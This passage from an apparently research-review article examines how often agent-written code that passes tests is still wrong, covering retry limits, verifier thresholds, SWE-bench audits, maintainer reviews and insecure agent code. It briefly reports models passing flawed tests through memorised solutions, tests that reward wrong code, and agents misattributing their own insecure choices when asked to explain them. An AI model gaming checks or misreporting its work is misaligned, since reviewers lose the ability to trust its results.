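Weaker models had lower accepted accuracy, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Repeated attempts can't raise a model's accuracy above this level. If only 80% of a weak model's passing attempts are correct, it can't match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, however many attempts the weak model makes. On these exercises, several models' accepted accuracy was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. The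 effect came mostly from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 exercises in HumanEval+ and 128 of the 321 in MBPP+, fewer than 90% of passing attempts were correct.

The false passes were often ordinary bugs that the original tests didn't cover. One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. In another exercise, Code Llama 7B's code for sorting a list of number words kept only one copy of each word. Some other failures are less clear-cut, because an exercise may not specify what should happen when the input is empty.

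Wrong code that passed the original tests also tended to be worse in other ways. When Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow rules for naming, line length and comments, this code broke the rules more often than correct code did.

Iyengar later reanalysed the attempts that Stroebl and colleagues had released, and also ran 80,403 programs written for programming contests. Stronger models had a higher *f*, the share of wrong attempts that pass. On HumanEval+, it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes may be subtler, or fall mostly on exercises with weak tests. This result need not contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing attempts that are wrong. That share can fall even as *f* rises, because a stronger model makes fewer wrong attempts. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time with *f* at 31% would have an accepted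 accuracy of 97%, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time with *f* at 1.5%.

Stroebl and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on exercises that each required one short function. Current coding agents are far more capable and change large projects, so the heights of the ceilings and the straight line describe only the older models on those exercises. But the argument for a ceiling applies to any model and any check whose chance of a false pass stays above zero. Late passes also deserve less trust whenever tasks vary in difficulty, as they still do for recent agents.

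### When to stop trying

So far, a wrong accepted change has counted as no worse than no change. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the harm from a bug in working software can far outweigh the labour a correct change would have saved. Suppose a false pass does *C* times as much harm as a correct change does good, and that attempts use no resources. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if a correct pass is more than *C* times as likely as a false one, which means the probability that a pass is correct must exceed *C*/(1 + *C*).

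In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, this chance falls with every failure, from 87% on the first attempt to 34% on the sixth. Once it drops below the threshold, it stays there, so the loop should stop.

| Cost of a false pass, relative to the benefit of a correct change | A pass must be correct at least this often | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 |
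| 8 | 89% | 0 |

At a ratio of 8, even the first attempt isn't worth making unless someone reviews the result or knows that the task is easy. If attempts also cost money, the limits are lower or the same.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the same trade-off on their recorded attempts at HumanEval. For each limit up to 200 attempts, they took a model's attempts in random order until one passed or the limit was reached, and repeated this 1,000 times. A correct pass earned 1 point, a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored 0. When a false pass lost 4 points, the best limit was at most 5 attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and with a large enough penalty the best limit was zero.

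They explain this with a model much like the example above, using values for Llama 3.1 8B from their data. In this model, 58% of exercises are easy, and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of wrong attempts. The first change to pass the tests is then correct 84% of the time if it passes on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong change does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts.

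The best limit varied even within this study, so the limit of 5 can't be assumed to suit other agents. The share of false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could benefit from many more attempts when a false pass does little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference, and they don't say how much harm a false pass does in practice. A team that wants to set such a limit has to estimate its own figures by having people inspect a sample of passes from early and late attempts.

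A loop that repairs its work needs a slightly different rule, because a repair can break an answer that was already right. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) let α be the chance that a repair makes a wrong answer right, and β the chance that it makes a right answer wrong. If the current answer is right with probability *b*, one more repair is expected to help only when (1 − *b*)α > *b*β, or equivalently *b* < α/(α + β). If α is 30% and β is 10%, for example, the loop should stop once the answer is at least 75% likely to be right.

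On school mathematics problems under deliberately difficult conditions, the rule made 0.72 repairs on average and left 60.6 percentage points more answers correct than always repairing five times. Much of that gain comes from leaving correct answers alone. A coding loop whose check never rejects correct code would not gain this way, because it only sends wrong changes for repair. The rule matters where tests are flaky or another model does the checking, because those checks can reject correct code.

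Wu and colleagues also warn that the acceptance rate can rise over several repairs while the share of correct answers falls. This can happen if the repairs leave errors that the check is more likely to miss. If the check instead accepts a fixed share *s* of correct answers and a smaller fixed share *f* of incorrect ones, the acceptance rate is *f* + (*s* − *f*) times the share of answers that are correct, so the two rise and fall together.

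### Using extra attempts to pay for a stricter check

More attempts can make the accepted change more reliable if the loop also applies a stricter standard. Suppose a check scores each attempt, and the loop accepts only scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more correct attempts, but it may reject wrong ones at a much higher rate, which would raise *s*/*f*. The loop then needs more attempts to find one that passes.

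On the hard task from before, the original check passes one attempt in 17 on average, and 17% of the changes it passes are correct. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers *s* from 100% to 50% and *f* from 5% to 0.5%. Then 50% of accepted changes are correct, and the loop needs about 100 attempts for each pass. That is six times as much work, but the accepted changes are more reliable because the check is better.

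In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate accepted answers can become as the threshold gets stricter. They used the ROC curve, which plots *s* against *f* as the threshold changes. At the strict end of the curve, very few answers pass, so *s* and *f* are both close to zero. If the ratio *s*/*f* approaches *R* there, accepted accuracy approaches *Rp* / (*Rp* + 1 − *p*). It can reach 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one. Taking the best-scoring of many attempts leads to the same limit, but with a well-behaved curve it gives lower accuracy than retrying until an answer passes the threshold, for the same average number of attempts.

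A fixed test suite that only passes or fails code has no threshold to raise. Its *R* is *s*/*f*, and substituting this into the limit gives the accepted-accuracy formula. The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe therefore remains in this more general theory, but a check with a useful score can raise that ceiling.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any results from the first few attempts are compatible with an eventual accuracy of zero or of 100%. This is because the early results depend on the lenient end of the curve and the later ones on the strict end. In their experiments, a small model answered school mathematics problems and two other models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, scored the answers. Accuracy was about the same with either scorer when there were few attempts, but clearly differed when there were more. A trial with three attempts per task therefore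 doesn't reliably predict how a loop will perform with a hundred.

A strict check can also do harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar analysed 22 recorded attempts at each of 492 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The check was a language model's estimate of how likely a patch was to be right. With one attempt per bug, accepting only patches rated above 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. The settings produced by Iyengar's planning method were no check for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The method treats accepting a wrong patch as no worse than returning no patch, so a team that wants to avoid accepting wrong patches would have reason to use the check even with one attempt.

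Once an attempt has passed a pass-or-fail check, more attempts gain nothing, because a later attempt that passes is no more likely to be correct than the first. In Iyengar's simulations on contest programs, stopping at the first pass gave about the same success rate as continuing and saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

### The gap between the best attempt and the chosen one

Developers of agents often report the share of tasks that at least one of several attempts solved. A user who has to choose one attempt will have a smaller share of tasks solved. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, as determined by the benchmark's hidden tests.

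| Model | Random attempt | Selected attempt | Best available attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, average of six settings | 44.9 | 48.2 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7 | 45.2 | 50.6 |

For the gpt-oss models, always selecting the best attempt would score 16 points higher than choosing at random. The selection method gained 3.3 points, about a fifth of that. For Qwen3.6, it achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. Reporting only the best available attempt for gpt-oss would have overstated the method's result by 12.7 points.

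The method selects a patch without running any tests. It works with models that contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Chen and colleagues compare which experts process each patch, using only the quarter of tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. They submit the patch that most resembles the others by this measure. Choosing the patch with the most lines in common with the others did almost as well, at 48.0% for gpt-oss and 45.0% for Qwen3.6.

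Both approaches rely on agreement between attempts, which is only a modest guide to correctness. On tasks with both successful and failed attempts, agreement ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It can also pick the wrong patch when an agent makes the same mistake in three attempts and gets the fourth right, which is when the extra attempts were most useful. A good test suite might close more of the gap, but the experiment didn't measure this, and the hidden tests that identified the best attempt would not exist for a new bug.

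### Does checking every step help?

Errors also accumulate when a loop builds each accepted change on the last. If each accepted change has the same chance *e* of being wrong, and nothing later corrects it, the chance that a chain of *n* changes contains an error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, as *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) sets out. With the 95% accepted accuracy of the easy task, all the changes are correct in 61% of ten-change chains and 38% of twenty-change chains. Retrying each step until it passes doesn't remove this problem, because it leaves *e* unchanged.

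A loop can go back several steps when a later check suggests that an earlier step was wrong. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove what this can achieve in a simplified setting. A language model writes an answer in *H* steps. After each step, an imperfect check estimates the chance that the model would reach an acceptable answer if it continued as usual. An ideal procedure would produce each acceptable answer with the same probability as a model that wrote whole answers and discarded the unacceptable ones.

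Discarding whole answers gives the right proportions but can take far too long. In one example, the model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. If the model picks letters at random, it needs over 3,000 attempts on average to write an acceptable string of 20 letters. Checking each letter as it is written is much faster. With exact estimates, a procedure that only moves forward would also give the right proportions.

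But small errors in the estimates can add up. Suppose the check overrates every partial string that ends in "a" by 10%. The forward-only procedure then picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 10,000 letters would have about 5,238 a's rather than the expected 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations.

A delayed check can do more damage. In another example, each estimate describes the answer as it stood one step earlier, so it doesn't help choose the next step, and the forward-only procedure does no better than a model with no check. The estimate does show whether the previous step was good, but only a procedure that can go back can use that information. Coding agents have a similar problem because the first visible sign of trouble often comes several steps after the decisive mistake.

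Rohatgi and colleagues' procedure, VGB, stays where it is half of the time. Otherwise it randomly adds a step or removes the last one. The weight on adding each possible step is the model's probability of choosing that step multiplied by the estimate for the resulting answer. The weight on removing the last step is the estimate for the current partial answer. If that estimate is too high, the estimates for the possible next steps will be lower than it implied, and VGB becomes more likely to remove the last step.

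The proof depends on these weights balancing so that errors in the intermediate estimates cancel. In the long run, the time VGB spends at each complete answer then depends only on the model's probability of writing that answer and on the final check. If the final check is exact and every estimate is within a fixed factor of the truth, VGB can come as close as desired to the right proportions. The number of moves in one run grows roughly with *H*². A run may end partway through an answer, so getting a complete one may take about *H* runs, and the total number of moves then grows roughly with *H*³. If the estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, the bound on the moves in a run is 16 times higher than with exact estimates, but the answers are just as good.

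Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for cases where the estimates are accurate only on average and there is no exact final check. VGB then still assigns a reasonable share of the probability to most of the answers it should produce, though this share can shrink in proportion to *H*. No amount of running time guarantees that it reaches the right proportions.

These results come from a setting much simpler than ordinary programming. The experiments used tasks such as completing strings of balanced brackets and writing a short Python test with a model of half a billion parameters. The benefits mostly required extra computation. VGB can also remove a step completely and with almost no work, which a coding agent often can't.

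For a coding loop, the condition about the final check matters most. If that check is a test suite, any code that passes the tests counts as an acceptable answer in the theorem, whether or not it is correct. Going back at the right moments can greatly reduce the work needed to find code that passes. The probability that this code is correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), the same as if the agent had started from the beginning every time.

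## How often is a change that passes the tests still wrong?

For bug fixes in well-known Python projects, recent studies suggest that 10% to 20% of changes that pass the tests are wrong. The share is far higher for code that an attacker might target, because ordinary tests rarely check security. Each figure is 100% minus the accepted accuracy (the share of passing changes that are correct), so it depends on how good the agent is, how strict the tests are, and how the researchers decided that a passing change was wrong.

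### Why tests miss errors

A test suite tries a small sample of the possible inputs, so the errors it misses are mostly those that affect few inputs. Suppose orders at the online shop range from 1p to £100, which gives 10,000 possible amounts. The shop's original bug, which granted free delivery above £50 instead of from £50 upwards, produces the wrong charge only for orders of exactly £50. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen orders all miss that amount is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. It would take about 30,000 random orders to have a 95% chance of catching the bug. The agent's first attempted fix produced the wrong charge for 99 amounts, from £49.01 to £49.99, and 1,000 random orders would almost certainly catch that.

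Programmers do better than chance by testing where mistakes are likely, such as just above and just below a threshold, but they can do this only for thresholds they know about. An agent's code may contain a special case that the original programmers never considered, and the existing tests will reach it only by luck.

Tests also capture only part of what programmers want. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. Agents produced 25 patches that didn't convert the password to text. All 25 passed because the existing test used a password that was already text, but they would fail for a password stored as a number.

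Ordinary tests don't check for some kinds of fault. A test of the delivery charge, for example, runs one order and compares the charge with the expected amount. Code could pass that test and still charge a customer twice when two requests arrive at the same moment, take an hour to process a year's orders, let customers read each other's orders by changing a number in the web address, or be impossible for other programmers to follow.

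### GenProg and Kali

A well-known example of false passes comes from GenProg, an automatic repair system that predates coding agents. It made random edits to a program, kept the more promising versions, and stopped when one passed all the tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches and found that GenProg had correctly fixed 2 of the 105 defects. Part of the problem was that some test scripts did not check the program's output. They checked only that the program finished with an exit code of 0, which normally means that no error occurred. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's patches gave the right output even on the test inputs. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch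 correctness in automated program repair* that the tests for PHP, a programming language, also used the patched program to help check its own results.

That left 18 defects with at least one patch that actually passed the tests, and 16 of those 18 had no correct patch. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting code, for example by removing a line or returning early from a function. If a program crashes on a test input, skipping the code that crashed stops the crash, and the change fails the tests only if one of them depends on that code for something else. Some of the deletions removed safety checks and created new security holes.

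Qi and colleagues wrote Kali, a much simpler system that could only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's search had contributed. Kali found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly more than GenProg in both cases. One therefore could not tell from the test results whether a system had looked for fixes or only deleted code.

The researchers then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly. It produced no patches. They suggest that GenProg may have been unable to make the edits a correct fix needed, since a later system could reach correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could reach only 3 of those patches. They also suggest that the tests gave it little guidance, because most of the programs initially failed only one test, so GenProg had no score to measure whether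 an edit had come closer to a fix.

### Comparing a patch with the developers' own fix

Coding agents write many correct fixes, so a far smaller share of their passing patches is wrong, but the wrong ones are hard to find. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. It used the fix that each project's developers had adopted as a guide to the intended behaviour.

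SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. Wang and colleagues first ran all of each project's existing tests, and 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' fix passed.

Next, they built a tool called PatchDiff to search for differences that no existing test covers. PatchDiff shows a language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It runs each new test 20 times on both versions to exclude flaky tests. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the project's own tests.

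A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so the researchers read 77 of the 260 patches closely. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the bug report didn't specify what should happen. For example, users of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving certain figures and asked only for it to stop. With the agent's fix, a figure lost its connection to the drawing canvas after being saved and reloaded, whereas the developers' fix kept that connection.

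If the 77 are typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 had failed the project's own tests, though PatchDiff had not flagged them, for a total of about 97 of 877, or 11%. That counts every undecided patch as correct; if all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches that both searches missed.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. One was for SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, which mistakenly found imaginary numbers in the coordinates of ordinary points and rejected them, but only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The developers corrected the check, whereas the agent made SymPy skip it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. No test covered that case, just as no test used the behaviour that GenProg's deletions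 removed. Six more patches fixed only some of the affected cases, and the other five contained unnecessary changes or coding errors.

### The same patches under stricter tests

Yu and colleagues went further and had GPT-5 write new tests for all 500 tasks. They first collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. GPT-5 then wrote general tests of each fix, followed by tests for nearby lines that no test had yet run. Finally, it wrote subtly wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests that would reject them.

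The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 used the wrong logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

The general tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for lines that no other test had run raised this only to 198, while tests aimed at the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. To find a mistake in a line of code, a test must both run the line and compare the result with the right answer. A project whose tests run every line may therefore still accept many wrong changes.

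New tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs and found that, on 53 of the 500 tasks, some tests required details of the developers' own fix that a different but correct patch would not share. They revised those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure, which falls to 15.2% if the 53 tasks are left out.

An earlier method of adding tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. The difference between 1% and 20% therefore comes entirely from the tests, and a low rate of wrong passes may mean only that the added tests missed many errors.

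Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Their tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that reject correct changes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the description.

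One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to create for their own fix. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name failed before any test had run. An agent that reverts every change that fails such a check could discard correct work indefinitely.

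The 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and those are more likely than others to have faulty tests. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have serious flaws. Some models passed such tests anyway because they had been trained on the solutions. On one Django task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter from a later release, `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't explicitly ask for. A pass on such a task may show only that the model has memorized the project's history.

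OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

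Some of these broken tasks have tests that enforce details or requirements missing from the description, so they reject correct changes. Others have tests that check too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete fixes. Weak tests of this second kind were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Both figures probably underestimate how often weak tests occur, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Those records are good evidence of tests that reject correct changes, but when an incomplete fix passes, there is no failure to investigate.

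Overly strict tests lower an agent's score and weak tests raise it, so a benchmark's total can look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The errors do not cancel out for someone who uses the code, because each false pass puts a faulty change into the program, and rejecting a correct change does not repair it.

### What maintainers would accept

A change can behave correctly and still be unfit to keep. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether projects would accept code written by agents. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) by five AI models. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes join a project's main code.

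Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a main reason. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. To account for this, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's pull requests for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

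After this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable pull request was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share with one that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

This doesn't mean that half of them were wrong, because the maintainers could also object to a change's quality. They could say that it did not fix the problem, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, which includes long-winded code and ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two objections are about functional faults, and how often each objection came up depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that hadn't fixed the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes went from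 failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models.

Small complaints about style don't seem to explain the whole gap. METR also counted how often maintainers thought a change was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this more lenient standard. The agents still scored only about half as high by this measure as they did on the tests.

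METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted its work only once, whereas human programmers usually revise a pull request after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality complaints. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

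### Code that works but is not secure

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested the same agent-written code for both function and security. For each of 150 security holes in real software, they removed the code that contained it and gave an agent a description of what the missing code should do. They repeated this with three different amounts of code removed, from a single function to a large part of the project, which made 450 tasks. The descriptions never mention security. One set of hidden tests checks that the new code works, and another attempts the attack that the original code allowed.

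| Model | Works (% of tasks) | Works and resists the attack (% of tasks) | Vulnerable (% of working code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 75.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 75.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 82.0 |

Of the six models, Kimi-K3 scored highest for working code but lowest for code that was also secure, so a team that chose a model by functional test scores alone would have picked the least secure one.

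In one task, the agents had to write a service that attaches disks and shared folders to a server by running the system's `mount` command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 inserted the folder's path into a command string that they sent to the shell, which treats a semicolon as the start of a new command. Anyone who could set the path could add a semicolon and another command, and the server would run it. The other four models supplied the path as a separate argument, which the shell never interprets. All six versions passed the same 12 functional tests because none of them used a malicious path.

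Agents were best at avoiding mistakes in how a program uses memory, such as reading past the end of a list. They wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts at those tasks, probably because checking for the end of a list is part of writing a loop well. They almost never prevented leaks of private information (0.7%) or stopped a server from fetching things it shouldn't on a stranger's behalf (2.4%). Preventing these requires deciding who may see what, which the task descriptions don't specify. In one such task, the code had to load files from a user-supplied address. None of the six models restricted the code to the folder where those files belonged, so it would also read the server's system files.

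The agents can write more secure code than they do unprompted. When Wu, Ge and their colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1. The share of solutions that worked, secure or not, changed by at most about three points. Even with the reminder, more than half of the tasks had no solution that both worked and was secure.

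These rates don't apply to ordinary changes, because the original code in every task had contained a security hole and the researchers favoured the more complicated cases. The delivery-charge fix, for instance, gives an attacker much less to exploit. The tests also check for only one known weakness per task, so code that passes them may have others.

An earlier benchmark, from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. The best combination of model and agent software, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the 186 feature requests. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so 79% of the working ones were vulnerable. Hints about likely weaknesses made the agent's code more secure but lowered the share that worked by about 7 percentage points.

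A vulnerability that gets past the tests can also spread to code that agents write later. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the existing code was insecure. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. The share of correct and secure applications was 3.4 points lower when the unrelated applications were insecure than when there were none.

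Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents recognised the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, the agents attributed the choice to another part of the project in 76.5% of cases. The earlier calculation for a chain of accepted changes used the same chance of error for every change, but if agents copy accepted mistakes, one wrong change that passes the tests makes later ones more likely.

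### Which rates can be compared

The figures range from about one in ten to nearly nine in ten, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Passing changes examined | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GenProg's patches for 18 defects | No correct patch for the defect | 89% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches by three agents | Faulty behaviour, as judged by the researchers | About 11% (estimate) |
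| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches by 30 agents | Failing at least one added test | 20% |
| METR | Pull requests by five models | Unacceptable to a maintainer for any reason | About half (adjusted) |
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | Code by six models for security-sensitive tasks | Open to a known attack | 72–82% |

Results can be fairly compared when either the changes or the check is the same. UTBoost and SWE-ABS can be compared because both ran their tests on the same 11,041 patches. The six models in the security benchmark can be compared because they all attempted the same tasks. Wang and colleagues' 7.8% and 11% also describe the same set of patches, so they show roughly how much the projects' own tests would miss.

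Comparing rows of the table is much riskier. The increase from 11% in Wang and colleagues' study to 20% in Yu and colleagues' doesn't show that agents became less reliable, even though both studies used the same benchmark. The later study covered more agents and used stricter tests. It also counted a failed test as an error, whereas Wang and colleagues left doubtful cases undecided. The two security benchmarks have different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't show whether models have improved.

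Wu, Feng and colleagues examined 33 studies and audits of this kind and declined to combine their results into one rate. They point out that Wang and colleagues read by hand only patches that PatchDiff had already flagged. The finding that 22 of 77 were wrong therefore does not directly measure how often passing patches in general are wrong. Even a verdict of "correct" can be uncertain. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, five developers per patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

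The studies of SWE-bench also differ from a working loop in that the benchmark hides its tests and runs them after the agent has finished. An agent in a working loop usually sees which tests failed and can adjust its code to suit them.

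## Can agents judge attempts with tests they wrote themselves?

When an agent's own tests pass, its change is only slightly more likely to be correct than before they ran. Tests from several separate runs are a better guide if the runs make different mistakes.

Agents often have no other tests to rely on. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents changed in Java projects, and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. Projects seldom have tests for behaviour that doesn't exist yet, so an agent that needs to check a new feature usually has to write the test itself.

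### One misreading in both the code and the test

Suppose the online shop introduces £10 vouchers. The request says that free delivery depends on what the customer pays for the goods after using the voucher. The agent misses this and uses the price before the voucher. A customer who buys £55 of goods with a voucher pays £45 for them and should pay £4 for delivery, but the agent's code charges nothing. The agent then writes this test:

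`assert delivery_charge(goods=55, voucher=10) == 0`

The test checks that the charge is zero, and it is, so the test passes. A hundred more tests with other prices would not expose the mistake if the agent worked out every expected answer from the same misreading.

In the formula for accepted accuracy, such a test pushes *f*, the chance that a wrong attempt passes, towards 1, and lowers *s*, the chance that a correct attempt passes. If a later attempt follows the request correctly and charges £4, it fails the test and the loop reverts it. This can happen even when the agent isn't gaming the test.

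### Tests written after the code

An agent that writes tests after the code can also copy the code's mistakes into the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve short programming exercises, and collected their wrong solutions. They then asked the same models to write tests. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one.

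Tests written in the same conversation as the wrong code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation, from the task description alone, detected 25%. In another comparison, models that started afresh but saw the wrong code alongside the description detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than models that saw the code alone. A model that can see the code seems to take most of its tests' expected answers from it. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question its tests afterwards, did not remove the effect.

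Tests from the same conversation and tests from a new one both ran more than 95% of the lines, so the difference probably lies in their expected answers. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) gives an example in which a test generated from faulty code required a result to be false, while one generated from the correct code required it to be true.

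Even the tests based on the description missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had kept only the fault that was hardest to expose for each exercise, so an ordinary mixture of faults would be easier to catch. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) reports that working out expected results from a written specification improved detection, but that people still needed to check those results. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests before code and then improves both. The agent did better than the methods it was compared with, though many of its remaining failures came from tests that missed a defect. Writing the tests first stops the agent from copying a mistake from the code into the tests, but it doesn't help if the agent has misread the request.

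Agents can still write thorough tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared agents with human programmers by mutation score, which is the share of small, deliberately inserted faults that the tests catch. Claude's tests caught 75%, Cursor's 65%, the humans' 57% and Codex's 55%. A mutation score measures how well tests detect changes in what the code does now. The mistaken voucher test could score well, because it would fail if somebody changed the calculation, even to correct it.

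### What a pass was worth on FeatureArc

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents can rely only on their own checks. Its benchmark, FeatureArc, contains 73 tasks from the histories of 53 software projects. In each task, an agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent adds a command that starts a job, then one that waits for the job to finish, then support for files.

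The agent gets a written specification for each stage, with the required behaviour and the names other code will use. It works in one continuous conversation, on its own code from the earlier stages, and can run any tests. The researchers check each stage with hidden tests, but they don't tell the agent the result or revert a failed stage. They ran ten agents, built on models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

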